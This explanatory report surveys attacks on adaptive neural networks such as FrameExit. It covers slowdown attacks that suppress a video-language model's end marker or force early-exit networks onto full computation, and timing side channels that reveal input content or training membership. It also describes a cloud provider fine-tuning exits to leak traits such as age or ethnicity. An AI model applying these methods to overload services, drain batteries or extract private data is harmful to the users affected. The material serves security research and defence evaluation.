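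Newer recognisers are still vulnerable to attacks that change their answers. *VCR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the robustness of video classifiers, reports that attacks designed to produce a particular wrong answer succeeded more than 60% of the time against many models. TAdaFormer, which adapts how it combines information over time, was the most resistant, and successful attacks on it required changes that were more visible.

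Attackers can also interfere with conditional computation in a video recogniser. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model in which a router picks one of four expert networks for each clip. The attack changed the pixels to make the router favour the expert it had originally rated lowest. On UCF101, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 reduced accuracy from about 49% to 18%, even though the model had been trained on adversarial examples. A standard attack on the router left accuracy at 42%. Attacking the router and the whole model together reduced it to 5%.

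This attack is closer to FrameExit's situation, because small changes to a video disrupted a learned module that determines which part of the network runs. But the router always picks exactly one expert, so the attack reduced accuracy without adding computation. It also required access to the weights. A stopping gate might be easier or harder to manipulate than a router that chooses among four experts.

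### Why video-language models can be slowed far more

A video-language model writes its answer one token at a time until it produces an end marker or reaches a set limit. An attacker who suppresses the end marker can make an answer that would normally be "yes" hundreds of times longer. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *VidDoS*, did this by replacing the same corner of every frame with a small square. They used the model's weights to optimise the square once for each model and dataset, then pasted it onto new videos without further computation.

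The optimisation rewards long, repetitive text and penalises the words "yes" and "no" and the end marker at the start of the answer. It also lowers the probability of the end marker over the next several tokens. The experiments covered three models and three datasets, of which two contained driving footage, with a limit of 512 tokens. In the most extreme case, Video-LLaVA's average output on driving videos grew from 2 to 411 tokens, making it about 206 times as long.

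The abstract reports that latency rose by more than 15 times, but that figure seems to be the increase in seconds. For Qwen3-VL on the same driving videos, average latency rose from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds, which is 15.41 seconds longer and about 97 times the original. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, latency rose by about 3.6 to 97 times, based on the times in the paper's results.

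The attack's strength also varied between experiments. For Qwen3-VL on driving videos, the average output without random sampling was 395 tokens in the main results, 173 in the tests of individual components and 487 in those of sampling temperature. A square optimised on one driving dataset worked well on the other, producing 487 tokens with LLaVA-NeXT-Video, but it produced only 63 on general videos.

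In a language model, as in FrameExit, an attack can multiply the work by at most the maximum amount divided by the normal amount. A FrameExit video that normally needs one frame can take at most ten times as much computation. A language model that normally answers in 2 tokens and has a limit of 512 can produce at most 256 times as much output. If its normal answer were 100 tokens, the most it could produce would be only about 5 times as much. Gu and colleagues also note that when any output-length attack reaches the token limit, the reported increase depends largely on how the operator set that limit.

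*ChronoPatch* (2026) later showed that an attack on still images can work without access to a model's weights, using only its final responses. On photographs from the MSCOCO collection, the attack raised the latency of image-language models by 48% to 293%, and InternVL3's average response came close to its limit of 1,024 tokens.

Simple edits to a video can also make a model's output repetitive. *VideoSTF* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) added, deleted, replaced, reversed or shuffled the sampled frames and queried ten video-language models up to 30 times per video. With the most effective combination of edit and model, 98% of the videos that had produced normal answers produced repetitive ones after editing. But an answer counted as repetitive if any sequence of five tokens appeared twice. Most of the repetition was moderate, and answers that ran to the token limit were concentrated in a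 few models. Repetition was also common without an attack, affecting up to 91% of one model's answers. The experiment shows that editing frames can disturb the output without access to the weights, but it is much weaker evidence of a slowdown than *VidDoS*.

### How long a change to one frame lasts

Tang and colleagues found that two attacks designed for images hardly lengthened the output of video-language models. They argue that such attacks fail because these models combine features across frames, which dilutes a change to any one frame. Their experiments don't test this explanation, because they never varied the number of altered frames. They had adapted both image attacks to alter all the sampled frames, and their own attack also placed a square in every frame.

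The size of the change explains the results better than the number of frames changed. Qwen3-VL's output reached 173 tokens when Tang and colleagues replaced the corner with a square, but stayed at 2 when they added a faint pattern to the corner of just as many frames.

Other experiments show that altering a few frames can have a large effect. Hwang and colleagues changed models' answers by altering one frame in 32, although those models were classifiers. When Cao and colleagues replaced two of 32 frames with frames from another video, the share of repetitive answers from one video-language model rose from 8% to 17%. Blurring, masking or compressing the same two frames, or adding noise to them, changed that share by at most two percentage points.

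In FrameExit, the effect of altering one frame depends on the pooling. Suppose an attacker raises a feature to 5.0 in the middle frame, which is processed first, and the feature is 0.4 in the other nine frames. Under max pooling, it stays at 5.0 in all ten summaries. Under average pooling, it falls to 2.7 after two frames and 0.86 after ten. A false sign of a rival class in one frame could therefore keep every later classifier uncertain under max pooling, which FrameExit used on ActivityNet and Mini-Kinetics. On HVU, where the possible increase in computation is largest, FrameExit used average pooling, so the attacker would probably have to alter several frames.

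Max pooling also limits the attacker, because a single altered frame can't lower a feature value that an unaltered frame has raised. If a later frame clearly shows a sail, the evidence for windsurfing enters the summary and stays there. But a false feature can persist too, which makes successive summaries more alike and could make a gate more likely to open.

Neither kind of pooling protects the first exit, because the first summary comes entirely from the middle frame. If the first gate opens, no other frame can dilute or correct that summary.

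## What does the stopping time reveal about the input?

An observer can learn about an input just by timing the network's answer. *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains timing leakage with a process that has two possible inputs. If the running times for the two inputs follow different distributions, anyone who measures the time can make an informed guess about which input was used. In an early-exit network, the running time depends on which exit is taken, which in turn depends on the input.

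### From the time to the exit

The exits of an image network are easy to tell apart by their timing on a machine running little else. *Weaponizing the Exit* timed a VGG-16 with six exits on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. The average times were 0.41, 0.73, 1.02, 1.33, 1.68 and 1.96 milliseconds, and times at the same exit typically varied by 0.02 milliseconds or less. Smoothing the recorded times into a curve gives a peak for each exit. Using the low points between peaks as boundaries identified the correct exit for 99.6% of images.

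Stopping times are harder to tell apart when other programs are running on the same machine. In *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) identified almost every exit when each network had a graphics card to itself. When four networks shared each card, average accuracy ranged from 71% to 99.7%, depending on the network and dataset.

Network delay adds noise, but an observer who can repeat a query can average it out. If two exits differ by d milliseconds and the delay has a standard deviation of σ, the test that Li and colleagues use requires about

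N = 2 × (1.96 σ / d)²

measurements of each input to tell the exits apart with 95% confidence. Akinsanya and Brennan (2024), in *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, measured a standard deviation of 1.1 milliseconds on an internet connection spanning about 700 miles. Exits 3 milliseconds apart would then need about one measurement, while exits 0.3 milliseconds apart, as in the VGG-16 above, would need about 100. Someone eavesdropping on another person's query usually gets only one.

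Making the total times equal doesn't always hide which exit the network used. *GATEBLEED* (2025) tested an early-exit network whose short and full paths took almost the same time. The processor's accelerator for matrix arithmetic powers down to save energy. How long a later accelerator instruction took depended on the network's path, and this timing revealed the path with 99.72% accuracy. Such an attack would require running code on the victim's processor, so it is a narrower threat than timing answers over a network.

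### From the exit to the content

The exit an input takes reveals something about its content if some classes leave there more often than others. In a speech recognition example from *Prediction Privacy in Distributed Multi-Exit Neural Networks* (Kannan, Feamster and Hoffmann, 2023), a two-exit network exited early on 61.6% of the inputs it recognised as "on" and 33.4% of those it recognised as "off". Its average confidence was higher for "on" (0.83) than for "off" (0.76), and the exit rule applied the same threshold to both words.

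Suppose an observer knows that the word is one of these two and considers them equally likely. Observing an early exit changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (early-exit rate for "on" / early-exit rate for "off") = 1 × 61.6/33.4 = 1.84

An early exit multiplies the odds of "on" by 1.84 and raises its probability from 50% to 65%. A late exit multiplies the odds by 38.4/66.6, or 0.58, and lowers the probability from 50% to 37%. Suppose the speaker repeats one word ten times, and the network exits early six times and late four times. If the exits are independent, the odds become 1.84⁶ × 0.58⁴, or about 4.3 to 1, which gives "on" a probability of 81%. If "on" had made up only 1% of the inputs, one early exit would have raised its probability to 1.8%.

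### Guessing the class from outside

The attack by Kannan and colleagues uses encrypted radio traffic, rather than latency, to detect early exits. A battery-powered sensor runs the first part of a network and contacts a server only if the network doesn't exit early. Encryption hides the message but not the fact that the sensor sent one. The attacker observes ten exit decisions at a time and guesses which class the network predicted most often for those ten inputs. In most of the tests, about eight of the ten inputs belonged to the same class, because sensors tend to record similar things in succession.

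Across ten datasets, at the most revealing exit rate for each, the attacker was right about 1.85 times as often as when the network chose its exits at random. On a real microcontroller that classified physical activities from sensor readings, the attacker identified the main activity in 52% of blocks, compared with 12% for random exits. That test covered only 50 blocks, so the percentages are rough. In simulation, the attacker named the activity from single exits on unrelated inputs 37% of the time, compared with 18% for random exits. On four datasets, increasing the number of exits from two to four raised the attacker's advantage from 2.2 times to 2.8 times.

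Kannan and colleagues tested two remedies. The first sets a separate threshold for each class so that all classes exit early equally often. It reduced the attacker's average advantage to between 1.12 and 1.16 times and lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points, but it stopped working when the test images came from a slightly different source than the images used to set the thresholds. The second makes exits partly random and reduced the advantage to 1.02 times. Choosing exits by top probability normally gives 2.3 points more accuracy than choosing them at random, but this remedy kept only 0.6 points of that gain.

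Akinsanya and Brennan used response times. Their attacker is on the victim's local network, can time encrypted traffic and can send queries to the same service. From images with known labels, the attacker trains a small network to guess the label from the response time. The server handles each request separately, without batching. These are the results for photographs of skin moles, half of them benign and half malignant, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time:

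| Network | Correct guesses overall | Correct guesses in the most revealing time range | Share of images in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, static | 47% | 47% | 100% |
| AlexNet with exits | 70% | 83% | 27% |
| Shallow-Deep Network | 64% | 67% | 3% |
| MSDNet | 68% | 89% | 21% |
| RANet | 72% | 95% | 23% |

All four networks with exits tended to finish sooner on benign moles, so a quick answer suggests that the mole is benign, while a slow answer is less informative. The static networks leaked no measurable information.

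The paper's headline result, that timing can make a correct guess 9.89 times as likely, comes from BlockDrop, a network that skips blocks. It applies to the 4.8% of CIFAR-10 images whose running times fell within one range, where the attacker guessed correctly 98.9% of the time. Across all the images, the attacker was right 26% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Early-exit networks leaked less on this dataset, and the attacker was right 14% to 16% of the time.

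The attack also worked over the internet, where 69% of guesses about moles with RANet were correct overall. However, Akinsanya and Brennan built the timing profiles by averaging five measurements per image on the local network and ten over the internet. An eavesdropper who sees each query only once would probably guess less accurately.

### Testing for training data

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular example was in a network's training data. If the training data came from a hospital, a successful attack may reveal that someone was a patient there. Li and colleagues tested such attacks on six datasets and eight architectures. Half of the test examples came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

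Adding exits initially appeared to protect privacy. A standard attack that uses class probabilities to guess whether an example was in the training set was right 87% of the time for an ordinary VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, but only 59% on average for versions with exits. The networks with exits had a smaller gap between their losses on training examples and on new ones, which made the two harder to tell apart.

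Knowing which exit an example took restored some of the attacker's advantage, raising the attack's accuracy from 68% to 77% on a WideResNet with exits, also trained on CIFAR-100. Training examples tend to leave early because the network is more confident about them, so a late exit suggests that an example was not in the training set. Noise hinders this attacker less than it hinders an eavesdropper, because the attacker already has the example and can submit it repeatedly.

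Li and colleagues propose a defence called TimeGuard, which delays each answer by a random-looking amount. It calculates the delay from the input and a secret key, so the same query always gets the same delay and an attacker can't average it out by repeating the query. With a long enough delay, knowing the response time no longer improved the attack. Early exit still saves as much computation, but the delays cancel some of the gain in speed.

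### A model built to leak

These attackers observe whatever link the network happens to have between content and exit, and that link may be weak. *FedLeaks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2026) notes that not all adaptive networks are vulnerable and considers an attacker who can influence training. *Weaponizing the Exit* considers an attacker who controls the whole model.

The attacker is a cloud provider that supplies the network and runs it for customers. Privacy rules or hardware isolation prevent the provider from reading the images, the answers or any intermediate results, but it can still time each request. Before deployment, it fine-tunes a normal multi-exit network so that images with a chosen property tend to first be classified confidently at one particular exit, while other images tend not to leave there. The property can be unrelated to the network's task. When a request takes the time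 associated with that exit, the provider infers that the image has the property.

The experiments covered ten properties in four datasets. CIFAR-10 has no suitable labels, so the experimenters altered a tenth of its images. The other datasets contain faces of 50 people (a subset of VGGFace2), faces labelled by age and ethnicity (UTKFace) and microscope images of breast tumours (BreakHis). Every property applied to fewer than 20% of the images. Precision is the share of flagged images that have the property, recall is the share of images with the property that the attack flags, and the F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). These are the results for VGG-16:

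| Dataset | Property | Precision | Recall | F1 | Best baseline F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Greyscale | 77% | 85% | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Speckle noise | 78% | 80% | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 78% | 81% | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| VGGFace2 | Young male | 93% | 81% | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| VGGFace2 | White male | 96% | 79% | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| VGGFace2 | Black-haired female | 90% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
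| UTKFace | Child | 97% | 61% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| UTKFace | Senior | 89% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| BreakHis | Adenosis | 43% | 54% | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| BreakHis | Fibroadenoma | 45% | 78% | 0.57 | 0.19 |

The F1 score averaged 0.73, compared with 0.25 for the best baseline on each property. The baselines were random guessing and two ways of inferring the property from the exits of an untampered network. Random guessing alone averaged about 0.20, so the untampered network's exits revealed little about these properties, and most of the leak came from the tampering.

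The VGGFace2 results may overstate how well the attack works. The network was trained and tested on telling the same 50 people apart, so it could have learned which individuals to send to the chosen exit. UTKFace offers better evidence that the attack works on people the network hasn't seen before. Precision stayed high on that dataset, but recall was lower.

A customer would struggle to notice the tampering. Accuracy on the network's main task fell by less than 1.3 percentage points in every setting and rose on both face datasets. The saving in computation hardly changed for eight of the ten properties. It shrank more on BreakHis, where the untampered networks did about a third of the full computation and the tampered ones did 38% to 46%.

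The main results assume that the provider knows which exit each input took, but inferring the exit from measured times instead changed precision, recall and F1 by less than 1.6 points. Across three architectures, the provider identified the exit more than 99% of the time. Hardware isolation made this easier, because the networks ran more slowly inside the protected environment and the exits were further apart in time. The attack also worked when the provider supplied only the backbone and customers added their own exits, though less reliably. For example, the F1 score for white men fell from 0.87 to somewhat above 0.59.

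*Weaponizing the Exit* proposes two main defences. One makes exits random, so that the network stops at a confident answer only with some probability. The other adds a random amount of dummy computation after the exit. Both reduced the attack's F1 score, but also reduced the speed gained from exiting early. The paper tests them on only one property, greyscale images in CIFAR-10, and only simulates the dummy computation. It also suggests retraining the network on trusted data or inspecting its weights before use, but doesn't test either.

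### What a frame count could reveal

FrameExit probably leaks information in the same way, but this is inferred from its design because the experiments above used still images, sensor readings and sound. Ghodrati and colleagues found that some activities need more frames than others, so the number of frames processed reveals some information about the activity. At roughly 1.6 milliseconds per frame on their graphics card, FrameExit would finish about 14 milliseconds sooner if it stopped after one frame than if it used all ten.

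One frame count can't identify an activity among many. If 200 classes are equally common, each makes up 0.5% of the videos. An observer can name one class for each of the ten possible counts, so the observer can be right at most 5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The risk of identification is greater when only a few activities are plausible, or when a camera sends many clips of the same activity in a row and the observer can combine their frame counts.

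Several things would make it harder to infer the number of frames from the response time. With the 1.1 milliseconds of network variation that Akinsanya and Brennan measured, an observer would need about four measurements of the same video to tell seven frames from eight, but could easily tell one frame from ten. Batching could hide more, because if a server returns a whole batch together, each response time depends on the slowest video in the batch. A system such as Apparate, which sends each answer as soon as an exit is confident, would preserve the differences between videos. Decoding time also varies with a video's length and compression, and where decoding takes longer than recognition, this variation could exceed the few milliseconds that each frame adds.

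## When does lost saving become a failed service?

An attack that makes a recogniser do 1.6 times its usual work may go unnoticed on one system but leave another unable to respond to its users. In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues trace the difference to six conditions, none of which depends on the attacked network alone: the slowed stage's share of the total time, the time to spare before a deadline, any caps or timeouts, delays that build up, hardware shared with other users, and what the system does when an answer is late.

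### Slowing one stage of several

Suppose a request normally takes a time T, and the attacked stage accounts for a share f of it. If the attack multiplies that stage's time by A and the stages run one after another, the total time grows by a factor of

1 + f × (A − 1)

In FrameExit's lowest-compute ResNet-50 setting on HVU, an attack on the exits could multiply the backbone's computation by up to 4.8. If decoding the video takes as long as the backbone normally does, f is 0.5 and the total time rises to up to 2.9 times normal. If the backbone normally takes only a tenth of the total time, the total rises to less than 1.4 times normal.

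Measurements from driving systems show the same dilution. SlowTrack, an attack that fills a car's camera images with false objects, slowed tracking, the stage that follows objects from frame to frame, by a factor of 454 on average. The whole camera system slowed by a factor of 28. The formula implies that tracking normally took about 6% of the system's time.

A request misses its deadline D only if

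A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

If the normal time is 20 milliseconds, the deadline is 33 milliseconds and f is 0.5, the attacked stage must take 2.3 times as long as normal for the video to miss the deadline. FrameExit processes at most ten frames, which limits the average slowdown to 1.6 times on ActivityNet and 2.1 times on Mini-Kinetics, so a video that needs an average amount of computation would still finish in time. On HVU the limit is 4.8 times, so such a video could be late.

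Caps and timeouts stop a delay from growing, but the system then loses throughput or data. Gu and colleagues describe AESOP, an attack on a chain of several models. Batching, limited buffers and confidence thresholds did not neutralise it, and the system either processed far fewer inputs or discarded 96.7% of its data.

Delays last longer in systems that carry work over from one input to the next. A tracker keeps objects in memory for a while after they disappear, so false objects in one frame add work in later ones. SlowTrack raised the average number of objects held in memory from 20.5 to 1,678. FrameExit keeps nothing from one video to the next, so its delays can build up only in the request queue.

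### A server sized for average cost

Suppose an operator buys enough hardware for FrameExit's average cost to keep a server busy 80% of the time. If an attacker makes a share p of the requests run to ten frames, and the number of requests stays the same, the load becomes

load = 80% × [1 + p × (R − 1)]

where R is the full-to-average ratio. These are the results for the ResNet-50 versions, using the costs that Ghodrati and colleagues published:

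| Dataset | R | Load if every request needs ten frames | Attacked share that brings load to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet | 1.6 | 126% | 43% |
| Mini-Kinetics | 2.1 | 167% | 23% |
| HVU, β = 0.001 | 4.8 | 383% | 7% |

A server at 126% load receives 1.26 seconds of work every second, so after a minute it is about 16 seconds behind. Without a limit on the queue, the backlog grows until the attack ends. The setting that saves the most computation is also the easiest to overload, because the operator has bought the least hardware for it.

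The table's figures are based on the assumption that running time is proportional to GFLOPs. On the graphics card that Ghodrati and colleagues timed, processing ten frames took only 1.45 times as long as the ActivityNet average. With that ratio, the load would peak at 116%, and the attacker would have to send 56% of the requests to bring it to 100%.

Users notice the attack well before the load reaches 100%. Requests arrive irregularly, and a server can't save up its idle moments for the next rush. The less spare capacity it has, the longer each small backlog takes to clear. In the simplest queueing model, which has one server and random arrival and service times, the average wait is

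wait = average service time × load / (1 − load)

The wait is 4 service times at 80% load, 9 at 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. FrameExit's running times vary less than the model assumes, so its waits would be shorter, but they would rise in the same way. On HVU, an attacker would need to send only about 3% of the requests to raise the load to 90%, where the wait is more than twice as long as at 80%.

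An operator can rule out this overload by sizing the server for ten frames per video. A server that reaches 80% load when every video uses ten frames would normally run at 51% load on ActivityNet and 17% on HVU.

### GateDrain

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied a shared queue of this kind by attacking EdgeBoost, a published system in which a small image classifier on a device answers when it is confident and otherwise sends the image to a larger model in the cloud. The device model counts as confident when the gap between its two highest probabilities is at least 0.72. About 46% of ordinary CIFAR-100 images fall below that threshold and go to the cloud. The device model takes 1.3 milliseconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, and the cloud model takes 27.4 milliseconds on an A100 data-centre card.

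The attack changes each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 to narrow that gap. It worked to different degrees with different kinds of access:

| What the attacker has | Sent to the cloud before | Sent to the cloud under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The device model's weights, and a separate change for each image | 46.3% | 99.9% |
| Only the ability to observe where each image goes, with up to 31 tries | 46.3% | 88.5% |
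| One fixed change for all images | 45.9% | 78.8% |
| A substitute network | 46.3% | 69.4% |

An attacker who had the model's weights could send nearly every image to the cloud by changing colour values by just half a step out of 255. An attacker who is free to choose the images doesn't need to alter them and can simply pick from the almost half that already go to the cloud.

The attack also reduced the device model's accuracy from 73.1% to 28.8%. A separately trained cloud model classified 90.6% of the original images correctly and 82.4% of the altered ones.

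To measure the effect on other users, Gu and colleagues simulated the cloud queue using service times measured on the A100. The system as a whole received 50 requests a second. The cloud processed one request at a time, could handle about 36.5 a second, and held up to 64, including the one being processed. Without an attack, the cloud ran at 63% of its capacity. When half of all requests carried the perturbation, the load rose to 100%, even though the system received no more requests than before.

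The simulation tracked the 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish. For ordinary users whose images went to the cloud, it rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds, a 10.5-fold increase. The average computation per request only doubled, so most of the increase came from waiting. With 40% of requests attacked, latency was already 834 milliseconds. Above 50%, it levelled off near 1,755 milliseconds, about the time needed to process 64 requests, and the cloud rejected the excess.

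The factor of 10.5 is specific to this set-up. Other arrival patterns gave factors from 2.3 to 12.8, and lowering the rate from 50 requests a second reduced the factor to 2.7 at 40 and 1.6 at 30. The simulation left out network delay and used a single worker without batching or automatic scaling, so a large cloud service could behave quite differently. FrameExit on a shared server would in principle have the same weakness, because its gates also determine how much work each request adds to the queue.

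### Limiting what enters the cloud queue

Bounded Escalation, the defence proposed in *GateDrain*, limits how many requests each user can send to the cloud, without trying to recognise altered images. It also reserves half of the 64 places for authenticated users and serves those users first. An optional overall limit covers all unauthenticated users together. If the cloud turns a request away, the user gets the answer the device model has already produced.

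The hardest test split the attacker into 250 identities, each sending too few requests to reach its own limit. All the attacker's identities were unauthenticated, as were 13 of the 25 ordinary users. The latencies are 99th percentiles and cover only requests that the cloud accepted:

| Policy | Authenticated users | All ordinary users | Ordinary unauthenticated requests rejected | Estimated accuracy for ordinary users |
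|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% | 89.7% |
| Priority for authenticated users only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% | 89.7% |
| Bounded Escalation | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% | 89.5% |
| Bounded Escalation with overall limit | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% | 85.5% |

Priority alone protected authenticated users by making everyone else wait longer. The overall limit restored short waits for both groups, but it rejected more than half of the legitimate cloud requests from unauthenticated users, who then got a weaker answer from the device. Loosening the limit from about 15 to 32 requests a second cut these rejections to 3%, but latency for ordinary users rose back to about 1,550 milliseconds. Gu and colleagues found that a plain overall limit, without the other measures, achieved most of the improvement. They consider the full defence unsuitable for services with many anonymous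 users.

Even without an attack, Bounded Escalation rejected about 1.2% of cloud requests and raised the 99th-percentile latency for unauthenticated users from 166 to 260 milliseconds.

### Real-time deadlines

A system with a fixed deadline for every video already has to allow time to process ten frames, because some ordinary videos need all ten. If it meets the deadline on those videos, an attack on FrameExit's exits can make a video late only by making it wait while other videos are processed.

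Systems without such a firm limit are more vulnerable. Gu and colleagues tested TrackFlood, another attack that floods a tracker with false objects, on a Jetson AGX Orin with a deadline of 33 milliseconds per frame. A faint universal perturbation, which changed pixel values by at most 8 out of 255, slowed a system with one common tracker by a factor of 1.09 to 1.47 and caused no missed deadlines. A much more visible perturbation, with a limit of 32 out of 255, slowed a system with a different tracker by a factor of up to 13.5 and made every frame miss its deadline.

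The effect of a late answer depends on the rest of the system. In a driving simulator, SlowTrack caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. If a car stopped safely whenever its perception fell behind, the same delay would cause a loss of service instead of a collision.

When a system discards late answers, delays can also reduce its accuracy. *Denial of Deadline* (2026) simulates street cameras that get a quick answer from a small model nearby and a better one from a shared cloud model, if it arrives in time. The attacker sends short bursts of requests. The cloud adds workers when the load rises, but they take time to start, and the attacker waits for them to shut down before sending the next burst. Without an attack, 99% of ordinary cloud requests finished within about 100 milliseconds. The bursts pushed latency well past the 250-millisecond limit,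 so the system discarded the better answers after computing them. Unlike GateDrain, this attack adds requests, but it shows that automatic scaling doesn't necessarily absorb a sudden load.

Early exits can also help a system handle overload. *EdgeServing* (2026) tested a scheduler that can make networks exit early when their deadlines are close. The 95th-percentile latency stayed within 50 milliseconds at every traffic level tested when a very early exit was available, but exceeded 60 milliseconds under heavy traffic when the only early exit was late in the network. FrameExit has a classifier after every frame, so a server could use it in the same way, with some loss of accuracy.

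### Battery-powered cameras

A server with spare capacity can absorb extra work, but on a battery-powered device every extra operation shortens the running time. Suppose recognition normally uses half of a camera's energy, and energy use is proportional to GFLOPs. If an attack made every clip run to ten frames, the battery would last about 78% as long as usual at FrameExit's ActivityNet ratio and about 35% as long at the HVU ratio. Someone who can replace the battery may hardly notice the drop to 78%, but a remote camera could lose power before its next service visit.

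Cameras that send uncertain inputs to a server also spend energy on radio transmission. DeepSloth made a device send about 19 times as many CIFAR-10 images to its server, though the experiment did not measure battery drain.

Most of the energy measurements concern other kinds of attack. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) ran a tampered MobileNetV3, a static image network, on phones for 30 to 40 minutes at a time and recorded how fast the battery discharged. Google's measuring tool reports this rate only in steps, such as 36, 40, 45 and 52 per hour, so it can miss an increase of a few per cent. Gu and colleagues cite a study of small sensing devices in which poisoned training raised energy use about fourfold. They also describe DDAS, an attack that drains small devices by forcing networks with variable computation onto their longest path. These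 results make battery drain plausible for a camera with early exits, but they give no figure for FrameExit.

### How much survives realistic conditions

The strongest reason for doubt comes from object detection. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each object, and a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. Several attacks add thousands of false boxes to slow this step. In *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025), Monteuuis, Chen and Petit used their EVADE evaluation framework to test four of these attacks on 15 versions of the YOLO detector and seven hardware platforms. They conclude that "in their current form, NMS latency attacks are just fantasy".

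The attacks did not carry over to other versions or sizes of the detector, and universal perturbations made for one driving dataset failed on another. Each of three defences removed the attacks' effect on the number of boxes left after NMS. On graphics processors, even the largest possible number of boxes would not have used up a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On ordinary processors, the result depended on the detector's cap on the number of boxes passed to NMS. YOLOv5 allows up to 25,000 and could take two seconds, while YOLOv8 allows 8,000 and stayed below half a second.

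Gu and colleagues accept much of this but point out two limits. The conclusion about hardware comes from timing NMS on artificial boxes, not from running each attack on each platform. Also, the number of boxes NMS outputs does not measure how much computation it needed. Small devices may be more vulnerable too. In *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025), a detector under attack on a Jetson Orin NX ran at only 13 frames a second, and a defence raised this to 43.

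*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) found that most attacks aimed at a language model itself also work poorly in production systems. It instead attacks the scheduler that divides memory and processing time among users.

EVADE's argument based on caps also applies to early exits, since FrameExit never runs more than ten frames. Its argument that the attacked step is too small to matter doesn't apply, because NMS is a short step after the main network has finished, while each exit that FrameExit misses adds another full pass through the backbone.

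The evidence that attacks transfer between networks is mixed. DeepSloth's perturbations for VGG-16 barely affected MSDNet, but GateDrain, using a substitute network, still raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46% to 69%. An uploader who sends hard videos doesn't need transfer. Gu and colleagues tested GateDrain against twelve settings of defences that alter the image, including compression, noise and blurring filters, and an attacker who allowed for them still sent at least 99.8% of images to the cloud. According to their survey, researchers have made only isolated attempts to reproduce latency attacks outside the NMS family.

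The attacks on early exits in that survey are all research experiments. *Energy-Latency Attacks* describes the closest case to an attack on a live service, in which researchers slowed Microsoft Azure's translator, a different kind of model, by a factor of 6,000. No attack on early exits has been documented outside research, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because an operator could mistake a slowdown that doesn't change the answers for a run of difficult inputs.

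## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Some defences try to stop an attacker from changing the exit decisions, while others limit the work, delay or leakage that a successful attack causes. Limits have worked better in tests, but they disadvantage ordinary users with difficult inputs. Nobody appears to have tested either approach on FrameExit's gates, so the evidence comes from image networks, language models and object trackers.

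### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training data, with their correct labels. Hong and colleagues tested it against their own DeepSloth attack, using VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They first trained the network on images altered by PGD, the standard attack for causing wrong answers. They then added exits and trained those on altered images too. The table gives efficacy, with accuracy in brackets:

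| Images used to train the exits | No attack | DeepSloth | PGD against all exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (no defence) | 0.77 (89%) | 0.01 (13%) | 0.85 (10%) |
| PGD | 0.61 (72%) | 0.33 (70%) | 0.64 (23%) |
| PGD against all exits | 0.53 (72%) | 0.32 (70%) | 0.47 (35%) |
| DeepSloth | 0.74 (72%) | 0.44 (67%) | 0.82 (14%) |
| DeepSloth and PGD | 0.61 (73%) | 0.33 (70%) | 0.63 (23%) |

Efficacy is roughly the share of computation that the exits save. Based on the efficacy scores, the undefended network used about 23% of its full computation on ordinary images and 99% under attack, while the network with PGD-trained exits used 39% and 67%. The defence therefore cut computation under attack by about a third, but ordinary images took 1.7 times as much computation as before.

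Training the exits on DeepSloth images gave a better result, 26% normally and 56% under attack, but left the network almost as easy to fool as an undefended one. Every defended network also lost 16 or 17 points of accuracy on ordinary images. This loss was about the same however the exits were trained, so it probably came from the underlying PGD-trained network.

Training a network to resist wrong answers protects its stopping decisions poorly, because a correct answer can still have too little confidence to trigger an exit. Suppose an attack leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.05 and a wrong class with 0.90, giving a loss of 3.0. If training changes these to 0.45 and 0.40, the answer becomes correct and the loss falls to 0.8, but the network still misses a confidence threshold of 0.8 and keeps running. Training on many attacked images can also make a network less confident about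 unaltered ones, which would explain why the defended networks saved less computation even without an attack.

Language models fared worse. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack called WAFFLE, which replaces words with similar ones until every exit gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes. In one sentence, changing "He" to "Her" made the model run past all 11 early exits.

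They then trained models that use the patience rule on altered text. With a patience of 6, efficacy on two tasks was 0.04 even without an attack, compared with 0.24 and 0.37 for undefended models. The trained models saved so little computation that WAFFLE could no longer slow them, but it still cut their accuracy from 81% to 60% on one task and from 92% to 59% on the other. Lowering the patience to 2 raised efficacy only to 0.13 and 0.08. One model trained on WAFFLE's text reached an efficacy of 0.65, but its accuracy was just 53% on a task with two possible answers.

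The survey by Gu and colleagues describes later work aimed at the slowdown itself. Varma, Numanoğlu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned early-exit BERT models on text in which they had randomly swapped about 20% of the words or replaced them with synonyms. This moved the average exit under a slowdown attack from layer 11.49 back to between 6.1 and 6.4, no later than on normal text, but reduced accuracy on normal text by 8 to 18 percentage points. This is the strongest result for training as a defence, but the survey found no defence of any kind that had held against a slowdown attacker who adapted to it.

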